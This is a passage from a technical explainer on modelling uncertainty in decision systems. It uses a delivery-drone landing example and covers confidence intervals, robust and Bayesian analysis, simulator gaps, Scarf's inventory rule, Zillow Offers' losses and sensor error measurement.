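The two designers disagree about which part of the 5% is aleatoric and which is epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue in *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?* (2009) that this division depends on the modeller's choices. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes much the same argument and calls the distinction a decision about "where to stop refining".

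For example, the drone camera's misses look like pure chance in a model without the time of day. If they all happen at dusk, a model that includes the light explains much of this apparent randomness. A model could also include the picture itself. An ordinary detector gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture, so in that model the only randomness is in which pictures it receives.

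Authors also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. Guo and colleagues classify doubt about whether a die is loaded as aleatoric, although they add that enough throws would settle it. Most other authors would call that doubt epistemic and only doubt about the next throw aleatoric. Suilen and colleagues warn that an uncertainty set does not have to represent epistemic uncertainty. Whether more data would shrink the set is a separate assumption about the situation.

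In machine learning the dispute is mostly about formulas that try to split the uncertainty of a single prediction. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites two papers from 2024 that question whether the two parts can be cleanly separated in large models. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that estimates of epistemic uncertainty may themselves be uncertain. The most popular formula is

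epistemic part = H[p(z)] − E[H[p(z | θ)]],

where z is the outcome, θ stands for the unknown settings of the model, E is the average over their plausible values, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For the camera whose miss rate is 2% or 8%, the total is 0.2864 bits and the average entropy once the rate is known is 0.2718 bits. That leaves 0.0146 bits, so the formula classifies only about 5% of the uncertainty as epistemic. This is correct for the next obstructed landing, because knowing the rate would hardly help anyone to predict a single miss. But the same small share made the elevenfold difference over 100 landings, and a designer who dismissed it as negligible would be wrong.

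*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. It proposes starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs. The reducible part is the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected to remain after collecting unlimited further data. It depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected. For example, a million more daylight pictures would do little for the drone's performance at dusk.

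Common methods also overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty when they ignore a model's bias, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. For example, if all plausible versions of a detector are too simple to tell a grey box from grey concrete, their predictions will all be equally uncertain, and the formula will treat this uncertainty as noise even though a better detector might remove it.

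The argument for the division is that it tells the designer where data will help. Suppose the drone's team can pay for either more test landings or a lamp under the drone. The tests could show whether the camera's miss rate is 2% or 8%, but only the lamp might lower it. Bickford Smith and colleagues, who want to replace the division, accept that it has "clear utility" when looking for new data. They report that the epistemic part of the popular formula is often a poor predictor of how much uncertainty will disappear in the long run, but that it is a better guide than total uncertainty to which data to collect next.

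This defence seems sufficient for the designer of a decision system, with two qualifications. The designer has to say which data, collected under which conditions, would reduce the uncertainty, and reducing it may not be worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, the drone's crash probability is 0.16% at a miss rate of 2% and 0.28% at 8%. Both are below the 0.5% limit, so tests that only distinguished between these two rates would not change the decision to fly.

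*The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds a third category to this division, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right variables and categories. The diversion site that the drone's designers forgot is an example. Widening the interval around any of their five numbers would not have accounted for the missing site.

### Whether worst-case sets waste information

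Bayesians represent all ignorance by probabilities and update them as data arrive. They have a serious objection to worst-case sets, which leave out any knowledge that some models are more likely than others. Suilen and colleagues agree that ignoring such likelihoods may make the results overly conservative.

Suppose one camera in a hundred is made with a faulty coating that raises its miss rate from 5% to 30%, and nobody can tell which cameras have the fault. A worst-case analysis assumes the drone's camera is faulty, which gives a crash probability of 0.71%, so the drone fails its requirement. A Bayesian analysis weights the sound and faulty cases 99 to 1 and gives an average crash probability of 0.22%, which passes easily. Grounding every drone would be strange, because the fault is rare and the manufacturer has measured how often it occurs.

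The usual reply is that the average is only as reliable as its weights. If the manufacturer has inspected 10,000 cameras, the worst-case analysis does waste good information, but if the designers guessed the ratio, the figure of 0.22% suggests more precision than they have. This reply is weaker here because the average stays below 0.5% until about 57% of the cameras are faulty. Designers can often avoid relying on an exact prior by checking a range of priors, which amounts to putting an uncertainty set around the prior.

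A better reply is that the fleet average may be the wrong figure to compare with the limit. The fault stays with the camera, so one drone in a hundred would have a crash probability of 0.71% on every approach. If the limit of 0.5% applies to the fleet as a whole, the Bayesian is right and the fleet passes. If it applies to each drone, because the people who live near a pad always get the same one, then 1% of the drones exceed it, and the people near those drones face the higher risk whatever the fleet average is.

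Suilen and colleagues also describe a compromise, which is to require a policy that is robust against, for example, at least 99% of the probability in the prior. The drone would just pass this test, because 99% of cameras have no fault and the bound for those is 0.22%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the requirement was meant to protect, and the designers should settle this with whoever wrote it before they choose between a prior and a set.

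## Measuring how wrong the model is

The drone's designers need numbers for either a prior or a set, and what they should measure depends on how the model is wrong. It may have a wrong parameter, meaning a fixed quantity in its equations, such as the drone's mass. It may have a wrong probability, for example if gusts cause a crash on 0.2% of landings when the model assumes 0.1%. Or it may have a wrong structure, meaning that something can happen that the model treats as impossible. Weighing the drone will determine its mass, and more landings will narrow down the crash rate, but neither is designed to reveal an event the model leaves out.

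### A wrong parameter

In the drone model of Badings and colleagues, a force u applied for τ seconds changes the speed by uτ/m, where m is the mass. If the controller assumes a mass of 1 and the true mass is 0.75, a push meant to add 3 metres per second adds 4. Gusts can push the drone either way, so their effects partly cancel over a flight, but the error from the mass does not cancel because it makes every change in speed a third too large. A controller that keeps measuring the drone's speed can correct some of this error.

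*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) reports a simulation of such a drone, with a mass anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25 and almost no random noise, so that only the mass mattered. When the true mass was 0.75, a controller designed for a mass of 1 failed to get the drone to its goal safely, while a controller designed for the whole range succeeded. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) describes how to combine the two sorts of uncertainty by using probabilities for the wind and a range for the mass. The method guarantees a probability of success under the random wind that holds for every mass in the range.

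A parameter's range usually comes from a measurement and its tolerance. For example, the range for a delivery drone's mass could come from weighing it empty and with the heaviest parcel it may carry.

### From counts to an interval

For a probability, the usual evidence is a count. Suppose an event happens in k of n trials. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out the rates that would make this count too surprising. At a 95% confidence level, its ends satisfy

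P(k or more events | p_low) = 2.5% and P(k or fewer events | p_high) = 2.5%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval,

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05.

| Events | Trials | Exact 95% interval | Hoeffding 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0 to 18.6% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.048% to 0.184% | 0 to 1.46% |

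The point estimate is 5% in both of the first two rows, but with ten times as much data the exact interval is less than a third as wide. Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the event happened in half the trials or in none, so it is much wider than necessary for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compare several such methods and find that for rates near 0 or 1, the exact interval is the narrowest of the main candidates. For rates near one half, they prefer a corrected version of the Wilson score interval, another standard method.

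The 95% means that if many teams repeated the experiment, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Saying that the rate lies in one particular interval with 95% probability requires a prior distribution.

Both intervals assume independent trials from one unchanging process, and testers can easily break this assumption without noticing. Suppose the 10,000 trials in the last row are simulated landings that replay 1,000 recorded gust sequences ten times each, and all ten crashes come from the same sequence. The evidence is then one dangerous sequence in 1,000, and the exact interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, with an upper end three times as high as in the table. Neither interval accounts for changes in the process during the tests or after deployment.

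The more unknown rates a system has, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true rate. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the intervals. If five intervals each have 99% confidence, all five are correct with at least 95% confidence, because their chances of error add up to at most 5%. The higher confidence makes each interval wider. For 5 events in 100 trials, the 99% interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%.

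If the five sets of data are independent, 98.98% confidence for each is enough, but this saves few samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues find bigger savings by not estimating what they do not need. When an action has only two possible outcomes, one interval bounds both probabilities. A probability that cannot affect the property in question needs no share of the permitted error. The drone's false-alarm rate is an example, since false alarms cause no crashes. Together with the better intervals, these savings reduced the number of samples in their experiments by up to two orders of magnitude.

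The designers' estimate of the gust risk, g = 0.1%, comes from 10 crashes in 10,000 simulated landings with independent gusts. They round the exact interval to 0.05% to 0.2%. Rounding raises the lower end slightly, but only the upper end affects the bound on crashes. With the other four numbers at their point estimates, the crash probability at g = 0.2% is 0.32%, below the limit of 0.5%. On the same data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper end of 1.46%, which would have been enough by itself to fail the drone.

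The upper end of the 95% interval, 0.2%, is also an upper limit with almost 99% confidence, because if the true rate were 0.2%, only about 1.1% of such experiments would produce ten crashes or fewer. The designers can therefore divide their permitted error among five rates without raising that limit much.

### From the simulator to the real drone

The range for g describes how often a simulated drone crashes in simulated gusts. A simulator that is gentler than the real world creates false confidence, while a harsher one creates false alarms, and engineers look for faults the real machine does not have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies on the difference between simulated and real driving tests.

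Of these studies, 94% report a procedure for measuring the gap or validating a way to reduce it. But only 61, about a quarter, report measurements from more than one of four families: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that showing synthetic images look more like camera images does not show that a car which passes the simulated test would also pass on the road. They add that even the 61 broader studies do not establish which discrepancies change a test's result.

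A test that includes real parts can still differ from real driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares software-only tests, tests that connect a real vehicle to a simulation, mixed-reality tests and real-world tests. It finds that the first two simplify critical aspects of motion and sensing, that mixed reality makes perception more realistic, and that under some conditions a failure in one kind of test does not appear in another.

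A more direct approach is to run some of the same trials both ways and use the differences to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate a robot's real average score as

average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials + average of all simulated scores.

The first term corrects the simulator's bias, and the second uses many simulated trials. The method then computes a confidence interval for their sum. A poor simulator widens this interval because the differences between real and simulated results vary more, but the interval remains valid.

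One test of the method used a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with performance scored from 0 to 1. One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. It attempted each of 60 objects from five starting positions, both in reality and in matching simulations, and then up to 700 more objects in simulation only. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The 90% interval was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 wide with simulations added, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% on average. With π₀, a general-purpose robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

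When Badithela and colleagues removed the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The other three positions were easy both in reality and in simulation, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A simulator can therefore help distinguish easy conditions from hard ones without helping to predict differences among the easy ones, so a correlation measured in one test can't be assumed to hold in others.

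The savings are modest, and more computing increases them only up to a point. The differences in the 60 paired trials set a floor for the width, and 50,000 additional simulations did not get below it. The proof also assumes that the paired and additional trials come from the same distribution of environments. This holds only approximately in the experiment, because the team had only about 120 real objects and took the additional simulated ones from another collection, leaving out those with no real counterpart.

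For the drone, the larger problem is that gust crashes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 94% chance that 60 real landings will include no gust crash. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.2%, the team would need about 1,500 real landings without a gust crash. A drone with a true rate of 0.1% would complete that many without a gust crash only about 22% of the time.

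It may be more practical to compare paired real and simulated landings on something that varies every time, such as how far the wind pushes the drone sideways. Good agreement would make the range for g more credible, but it would not guarantee that the range holds for real landings, because crashes depend on the most extreme gusts and 60 landings would include few of them. Whether the weather at the pad resembles the simulated weather is a separate question.

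### Turning unknown noise into an interval model

The landing task has only a few states, but a drone in flight has a continuous position and velocity, and the wind can push it by any amount. Engineers often assume these disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution, which describes turbulence poorly. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) instead builds an interval model from samples of the disturbance.

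1. Divide the relevant positions and velocities into regions. Each region becomes a state, and one more state stands for everything outside them.
2. Give each action a target point. Allow the action in a region only if the motors could bring the drone from anywhere in that region exactly to the target in the absence of wind. With wind, the drone ends up at the target plus a random disturbance, wherever in the region it started.
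3. Collect N samples of the disturbance, add each one to the target, and count how many end up in each region. The same samples serve for every action.
4. Turn each count into an interval, and let the PRISM program find the policy with the best worst-case probability of reaching the goal without hitting an obstacle.
5. If this probability is below the requirement but the best-case probability is not, collect more samples and repeat.

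In the main drone experiment, the drone had to reach a target area within 64 time steps with a probability of at least 75%. The model had 25,515 regions and between 9 and 24 million transitions. The number of samples started at 25 and doubled each time, and the method could guarantee the 75% from 3,200 samples onwards. The drone took a short, narrow path between the obstacles in weak turbulence and a longer, safer path in strong turbulence.

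Badings, Romao and colleagues also built an ordinary MDP from the same counts, using point estimates. In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, its policies succeeded much less often than predicted, while the policies from the interval model did at least as well as their guarantee. This is good evidence for using intervals when there are few samples. The planner selects the policy with the highest estimated success, so with point estimates it tends to pick one whose risks were underestimated by chance in the sample.

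The guarantees can be quite cautious. In a second experiment, a satellite had to dock with another while avoiding a third. The guaranteed probability of success was 56%, while the simulated probability was 74%. Some of this caution is avoidable. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the formula used for the intervals is a weaker version of the one for the exact binomial interval. For 5 events in 100 trials at 95% confidence, the weaker formula gives about 0.6% to 17.2%, while the exact one gives about 1.6% to 11.3%.

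Confidence in the whole model depends on the sum of the error chances of its intervals. For the satellite, the researchers wanted 95% confidence in about 6.4 million distinct intervals at once, so they allowed each one an error chance of 0.0000000079. For the drone, they allowed each interval 1%. With more than 25,000 distinct intervals, these chances add up to far more than 100%, so their theorem gives no confidence in the drone model as a whole. The simulated flights suggest that the bound held anyway, but proving it would have required a smaller error chance for each interval.

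The samples and the test flights both relied on a standard mathematical model of gusts. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with few samples, but not how well the gust model matches real wind.

The method assumes that the disturbances are independent and that their distribution never changes. AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022), a short account of the earlier version of this work, mentions that wind strength may vary from day to day, and the best path may vary with it. A guarantee computed from samples taken on a calm day would not hold on a windy day. The method also requires the drone's exact mass, but the work on combining wind and mass removes this restriction.

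### Transitions the model lacks

If none of the N samples falls in a region, the method assigns that region a probability of exactly zero, which is a stronger claim than the data support. With 3,200 samples and the drone's settings, the method's own formula would give an upper bound of 0.42% for an unseen region. An outcome with a true probability of 0.1% has about a 4% chance of never appearing in 3,200 samples, and one with a probability of 0.01% has a 73% chance. If the unseen region contains an obstacle, the drone could hit it in reality but not in any of the models that the guarantee covers.

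Wider intervals around the other probabilities would not help, because they allow worse values for the transitions in the model but do not add a missing one. In the landing drone's model, for example, "landed" is a final state. Suppose a gust tips the drone over after touchdown on one landing in 200. With g at 0.2%, the calculation still gives a crash probability of 0.32%, but the true figure is 0.82%. Raising the upper end of g might happen to cover the difference, but the designers could not tell from the data on g how far to raise it.

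The most direct test is to compare logs with the model. Every recorded step should be a transition the model allows. If even one reliable record shows a transition it doesn't allow, the model's structure is wrong, however many landings went as expected. The logs have to come from the real drone, because the people who wrote the simulator may have left out the same event the model omits.

Designers can also test whether the state is missing information by splitting the results according to a factor left out of the model. If a quarter of the landings approached from the north and all ten crashes were among them, the chance of a coincidence would be about one in a million, so the state should probably include the direction of approach. In model learning, software infers the states and transitions from observations. According to Badings and colleagues, current versions for MDPs use point estimates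 of the probabilities and need extra assumptions to tell states apart, so they seem better suited to suggesting missing transitions than to proving that there are none.

Ruling out a missing transition requires an assumption about how rare it could be. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a method that assumes every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower ends of the intervals for all observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other outcome would have a probability below p_min, so the assumption rules it out. (They compare the sum with p_min itself, which looks like a slip.) If every landing had the same outcome and p_min were 0.1%, this would take about 3,700 landings at 95% confidence. A transition rarer than p_min could still be missing, and p_min cannot be determined from the landings alone.

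The designers could avoid this assumption by adding an outcome called "anything else" to the model and counting it as a crash. This changes the model's structure, and the new outcome's probability can then have an interval like any other. If 1,000 real landings produced nothing outside the listed outcomes, the rate of "anything else" would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Together with the 0.32% from the other causes, that gives about 0.61%, which is above the 0.5% limit, so the drone fails. Getting back under the limit would take about 1,630 such landings, and the result would apply only to similar conditions.

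## Bounding environmental and business uncertainty

A decision system can't control weather, traffic, demand, prices or regulation, and its designers must work with whatever historical data exists. The drone's designers could simulate ten thousand landings to estimate the gust risk, but they can't run repeated trials of real weather, parcel orders or changes in aviation law.

Such conditions mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The wind at a pad will always vary from one landing to the next (aleatoric). Designers might also assume standard-day conditions, as Khan and colleagues mention, but a year of wind records could correct that error (epistemic).

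### Three questions about the environment

Milliken (1987), in *Three Types of Perceived Uncertainty About the Environment*, distinguished three types of uncertainty that managers tend to treat as one. State uncertainty concerns what the environment will do, effect uncertainty concerns how that will affect the organisation, and response uncertainty concerns what the available responses would achieve. Sund (2015) describes state uncertainty as difficulty in assigning probabilities to events.

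Suppose a forecaster is almost certain that it will rain heavily on the landing pad tomorrow. The designers then have little state uncertainty, but they may not know whether water on the lens raises the camera's miss rate to 10% or to 40%. If they ground the drone and send the parcels by van, they may not know whether they can hire enough vans when demand is high. Spraying the camera with a hose would help them estimate the miss rate, and a contract with a van company might help them secure the vans, but a better weather forecast would help with neither.

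Milliken's categories describe what managers perceive, so a manager who has never thought of a ban on night flights will report no uncertainty about it. Ashill and Jobber (2009), in *Measuring State, Effect, and Response Uncertainty*, developed and tested scales for the three types, which nobody had fully done before. *Unpacking the uncertainty construct* analyses more than 2,800 decisions by people responsible for new products at software firms, and finds that the type of uncertainty influenced how willing they were to pursue an opportunity. This is a reason to ask the three questions separately, but it doesn't show that doing so improves predictions.

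### Known and unknown odds

The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where one can calculate the odds or estimate them from a long record, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for either method. In one of his examples of risk, some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but a producer who knows what proportion will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost. The producer has no such figure for the chance that the government will ban champagne.

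Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is different from the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about the car's mass is epistemic whether or not we have the manufacturer's records, but it is a risk in Knight's sense only if we have them.

A Bayesian can still give odds on a ban, and a business that has to decide today may have nothing better. But two equally well-informed people may give very different odds, so a guarantee based on those odds is as weak as one based on any other guessed prior.

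Most business quantities fall between Knight's two cases. A shop owner may know the shop's typical demand well but have almost no experience of extreme demand.

### How much stock to order

Suppose a shop buys an item for $1, sells it for $10, and must throw away any left over in the evening. Each missed sale costs b = $9 in lost profit, and each leftover costs h = $1. Daily demand D has mean μ = 100 and standard deviation σ = 30.

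If the shop orders x items, one more would earn $9 if demand exceeded x and waste $1 otherwise. It should therefore keep adding items until

P(D ≤ x) = b / (b + h) = r,

which is 90% here. If demand follows a normal distribution, the best order is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or about 138. If the item sold for $100, then b would be $99 and r would be 99%, and the best order would be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or about 170.

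In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf worked out what to order when one knows only the mean and the standard deviation. The shop's expected cost from leftovers and missed sales is

h(x − μ) + (b + h) E[max(D − x, 0)].

The last factor is the average number of missed sales. It equals half the average of |D − x| + D − x, and the average of |D − x| cannot exceed the square root of the average of (D − x)². This gives

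E[max(D − x, 0)] ≤ ½(√(σ² + (x − μ)²) − (x − μ)).

One cannot improve on this bound without further information, because a demand that takes only two values can reach it. Putting the bound into the cost and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives Scarf's rule:

x = μ + σ(2r − 1) / (2√(r(1 − r))).

The result is 140 for r = 90% and about 248 for r = 99%.

Scarf's rule minimises the worst-case expected cost but does not guarantee a 90% chance of meeting demand. With an order of 140, some demand distributions with the same mean and standard deviation would leave customers without the item on up to 36% of days. A shop that wants the 90% guarantee can use Cantelli's inequality, by which demand exceeds μ + kσ with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). For 90%, k must be 3, so the shop must order μ + 3σ.

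| Rule | What the shop must know about demand | Order for 90% | Order for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Mean, standard deviation and shape | 138 | 170 |
| Scarf's rule, for the lowest worst-case cost | Mean and standard deviation | 140 | 248 |
| Cantelli's inequality, for a guaranteed chance of meeting demand | Mean and standard deviation | 190 | 399 |

If demand is normal, Scarf's protection at 90% means ordering 140 instead of 138, which raises the expected cost by only about seven cents a day. At 99%, it raises the expected cost from about $80 to about $148 a day but lowers the worst-case cost from about $379 to about $299. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the shape of the distribution far above the mean, which the mean and standard deviation do not determine.

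For a shop that orders 248 items, the worst pattern of demand is about 97 items on 99 days in 100 and about 398 on the remaining day. A shopkeeper with sixty days of records would have a 55% chance of having seen only the 97s, and would then conclude that demand never varies. Sales are also capped by stock, so the records of a shop that stocks 138 items show how often it sold out but not how many more customers wanted to buy. A requirement about rare events therefore needs evidence about the tail, the extreme end of the distribution, where ordinary records contain the least.

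### Choosing the set of distributions

Scarf's rule is an early example of distributionally robust optimisation. The general method is to choose a set U of distributions and then find the decision x whose expected cost is lowest under the worst of them:

minimise over x the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[cost(x, D)].

This resembles a single-step robust MDP in which nature picks the distribution in response to the order. Scarf's U contains every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. Another common choice contains every distribution close to the recorded one in Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2025 survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, treats both choices within one theory.

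The choice of U can matter more than its size. Suppose the shop with the $10 item has good demand records, and allows true demand to differ from them by an average of five items a day. In the worst case, demand rises further above the order, where each extra item of demand costs the shop $9. If demand has no upper limit, this can add up to $45 to the expected daily cost, whatever the shop has ordered. The shop therefore gets a more cautious estimate of its costs, but its best order is the same as if it had trusted its records completely. If the shop limited the average squared difference instead, large differences would count for more against the limit, and the best order would go up.

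### Zillow's house prices

In 2021 Zillow Group, which runs a large American property website, closed Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. According to Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, the business needed accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

Zillow Group (2021) announced the closure and a write-down of about $304 million on 2 November, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Barton said that the unpredictability of prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought.

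On its earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) compared its returns with a target of plus or minus 2 percentage points. It had returned 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Because the second-quarter return was above the target range and the fourth-quarter return was expected to be below it, subtracting a constant from every offer would not have solved the problem.

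Meanwhile, Zillow's inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results*. Selling every home for 5% less than its recorded value would have lost about $25 million on the first amount and $188 million on the second. Owning more homes averages out errors that are independent from one home to the next. With 9,680 homes and a typical independent error of 10% each, the average error would be about 0.1%. But if the forecast for the whole market is 5% too high, the average stays 5% too high however many homes the company buys.

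Zillow Group's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) lists $407.9 million in write-downs. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax that year. Overpriced homes therefore explain a little under half of the loss. The rest includes staff, marketing, interest and $71.2 million in impairment and restructuring costs. The segment had already lost $320.3 million in 2020.

A write-down depends on a forecast, since it compares what a company paid with what it now expects to receive. Zillow's new forecast also seems to have been wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. When it announced the closure, the company expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The annual total leaves only about $104 million of write-downs for that quarter, although the two figures may not cover the same items. Zillow Group reported lower inventory losses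 than expected, and RISMedia (2022) quotes Barton as saying that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected.

In its annual report, the company attributed the loss to unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, made worse by the housing market, the pandemic and shortages of labour and supplies. It did not divide the loss among these causes, and the filings do not establish that a bad algorithm was responsible. In October the company had stopped signing new contracts because it could not renovate homes fast enough. A home that waits months for a builder may sell after the period its original forecast covered, so even a good three-month forecast could have led to a bad purchase.

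Homeowners' choices may have contributed too. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a buyer whose estimates are right on average can still overpay for the homes it buys. The filings do not show how much this mattered, or whether managers raised offers to grow. The returns from the earnings call do not isolate the forecasting error either. The company's usual measure of return also subtracts interest and the costs of renovating, holding and selling a home.

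The accuracy figure in the annual report is for the website's estimates of current value, which had a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. Someone planning to hold homes for months would instead need to know how accurate the forecasts for the date of sale were, and in particular how often they were wrong for a whole city at once.

In Milliken's terms, Zillow faced state uncertainty about prices and response uncertainty about how quickly it could renovate and sell. It could more easily calculate how a given price fall would affect the homes it already owned.

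### How often something lies on the pad

The drone's counterpart to demand is q, the probability that an obstruction lies on the pad. The designers estimate q at 2% because people found an obstruction on 10 of 500 visits to pads. The exact 95% interval is about 0.96% to 3.65%, which the designers round to 1% to 4%. As with gusts, only the upper end affects the bound on crashes. If q is 4% and the other four numbers are at their point estimates, the crash probability is 0.33%, below the limit of 0.5%.

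This interval describes visits like the ones in the record. Suppose the 500 visits were split evenly among five pads, and all ten obstructions were at one pad behind a supermarket. That pad was obstructed on 10% of visits, a rate at which the crash probability is 0.68% and the drone fails its requirement. The other four pads had no obstructions, so 2% is the correct average for the five pads but not the observed rate at any of them.

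For a pad the drone has never used, the number of pads in the record matters more than the number of visits. Even if all five pads had been good and chosen at random, as many as 45% of all pads could still be bad at 95% confidence, and more visits to the same five would not lower that figure.

The designers should therefore inspect a new pad before using it. If 74 independent visits found no obstruction, they could be 95% confident that the obstruction rate was below 4%. The visits should take place on the days and at the hours when the drone will fly, and repeated sightings of the same abandoned box should count as one observation. Even then, people may behave differently once deliveries begin, for example by leaving parcels for return on the pad.

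With the other numbers unchanged, the drone exceeds its crash limit once q passes about 6.8%. The designers can use this threshold without knowing how likely any pad is to reach it. For each new site, they can ask what would have to happen for the pad to be obstructed on about one visit in fifteen.

### When there are no usable data

Scenario planning applies this kind of question to events for which nobody can give a defensible probability. Planners choose a few important developments that are hard to predict and build a small number of consistent stories about the future around them. They check how each plan would perform in each story, look for a plan that is acceptable in all of them, and note the early signs that a story is coming true. Shell's planners made the method famous in the early 1970s by considering a sharp rise in oil prices before one occurred in 1973.

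Milliken's questions give the drone's designers a convenient layout.

| What might happen | How it would affect the drone | What a response could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby shop starts stacking crates on the pad, and q rises to 10% | The crash probability rises to 0.68% | A fence may restore the old rate if people keep the gate shut |
| A regulator requires a person to approve every landing | Questions to operators rise from 19,000 to 1,000,000 per million approaches, and 100,000 of them get lost | More operators can answer the questions, but the other site may not have room for the diversions |
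| A power cut, like San Francisco's in 2025, hits the district | The pad's lights and the radio link fail together | Diverting works only if the other site still has light |

Scenarios like these can reveal a bad plan with little effort. Requiring approval for every landing would cut the crash probability to about 0.12% if operators still wrongly approved only 1% of obstructed pads. But that error rate may rise when operators get fifty times as many questions, and the diversions would put a heavy load on a site that was barely covered in the original model.

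Scenario planning resembles the finite list of environments, but there is no reason to think its list is complete, so a plan's success in three scenarios doesn't bound its crash probability. Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. Shell's success is weak evidence for the method, since people rarely retell the scenarios that never happened.

The planners also have to decide how bad a scenario to consider, and this choice can determine the answer. Suppose a company that trades in homes can bear a loss of $100 million. If its worst scenario is that every home sells for 7% less than forecast, it can hold about $1.4 billion of homes. At 15% less, it can hold only about $670 million. Records that cover only years of rising prices can't show the company which of these scenarios to use.

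## Measuring sensor noise

A camera is easier to study than the housing market, because testers can put a box on a landing pad as often as they like and count how many times the camera misses it. But a sensor can make several kinds of error, and a test designed for one may not reveal the others.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose the drone hovers exactly 10 metres above the pad while its height sensor takes 100 readings. The readings average 10.5 metres and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of σ = 0.3 metres. The scatter is random noise, and the extra half metre is a bias. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of

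σ/√n,

which is 0.03 metres here. The average is almost free of noise but still half a metre too high, and more readings would not bring it closer to 10 metres. The helicopter's altimeter in the Washington collision had a bias too.

Some sensors turn a constant error into a growing one. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and adds it up over time to estimate speed and position. If its acceleration reading is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, its position estimate is off by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, or 18 metres after a minute. Engineers correct this drift with an outside reference, such as satellite positioning.

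A detector that only reports "obstructed" or "clear" can miss an obstruction or raise a false alarm. Either error can depend on conditions such as light or weather.

| Error | How to measure it | What repeated readings do |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Measure the same thing many times and calculate the spread | Averaging reduces it if the errors are independent |
| Bias | Compare the average with a more accurate instrument | Nothing |
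| Missed detection | Put obstructions on the pad and count the reports of "clear" | Little, if the object itself is hard to see |
| False alarm | Fly over clear pads and count the reports of "obstructed" | Little, if the cause is a stain on the pad |
| Error that depends on conditions | Repeat the other tests in each condition | Little while the condition lasts |

Misses and false alarms need separate tests because a single accuracy figure can hide either. If 2% of pads are obstructed, a broken camera that always reports "clear" is right 98% of the time.

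The drone's designers estimated the miss rate m at 5% from 100 test approaches to obstructed pads, in which the camera missed 5 obstructions. The exact 95% interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which they round to 2% to 12%. At a miss rate of 12%, with the other four numbers at their point estimates, the crash probability is 0.36%, below the limit of 0.5%. They also flew 1,000 approaches to clear pads and got 30 false alarms, a rate of 3% with an interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%.

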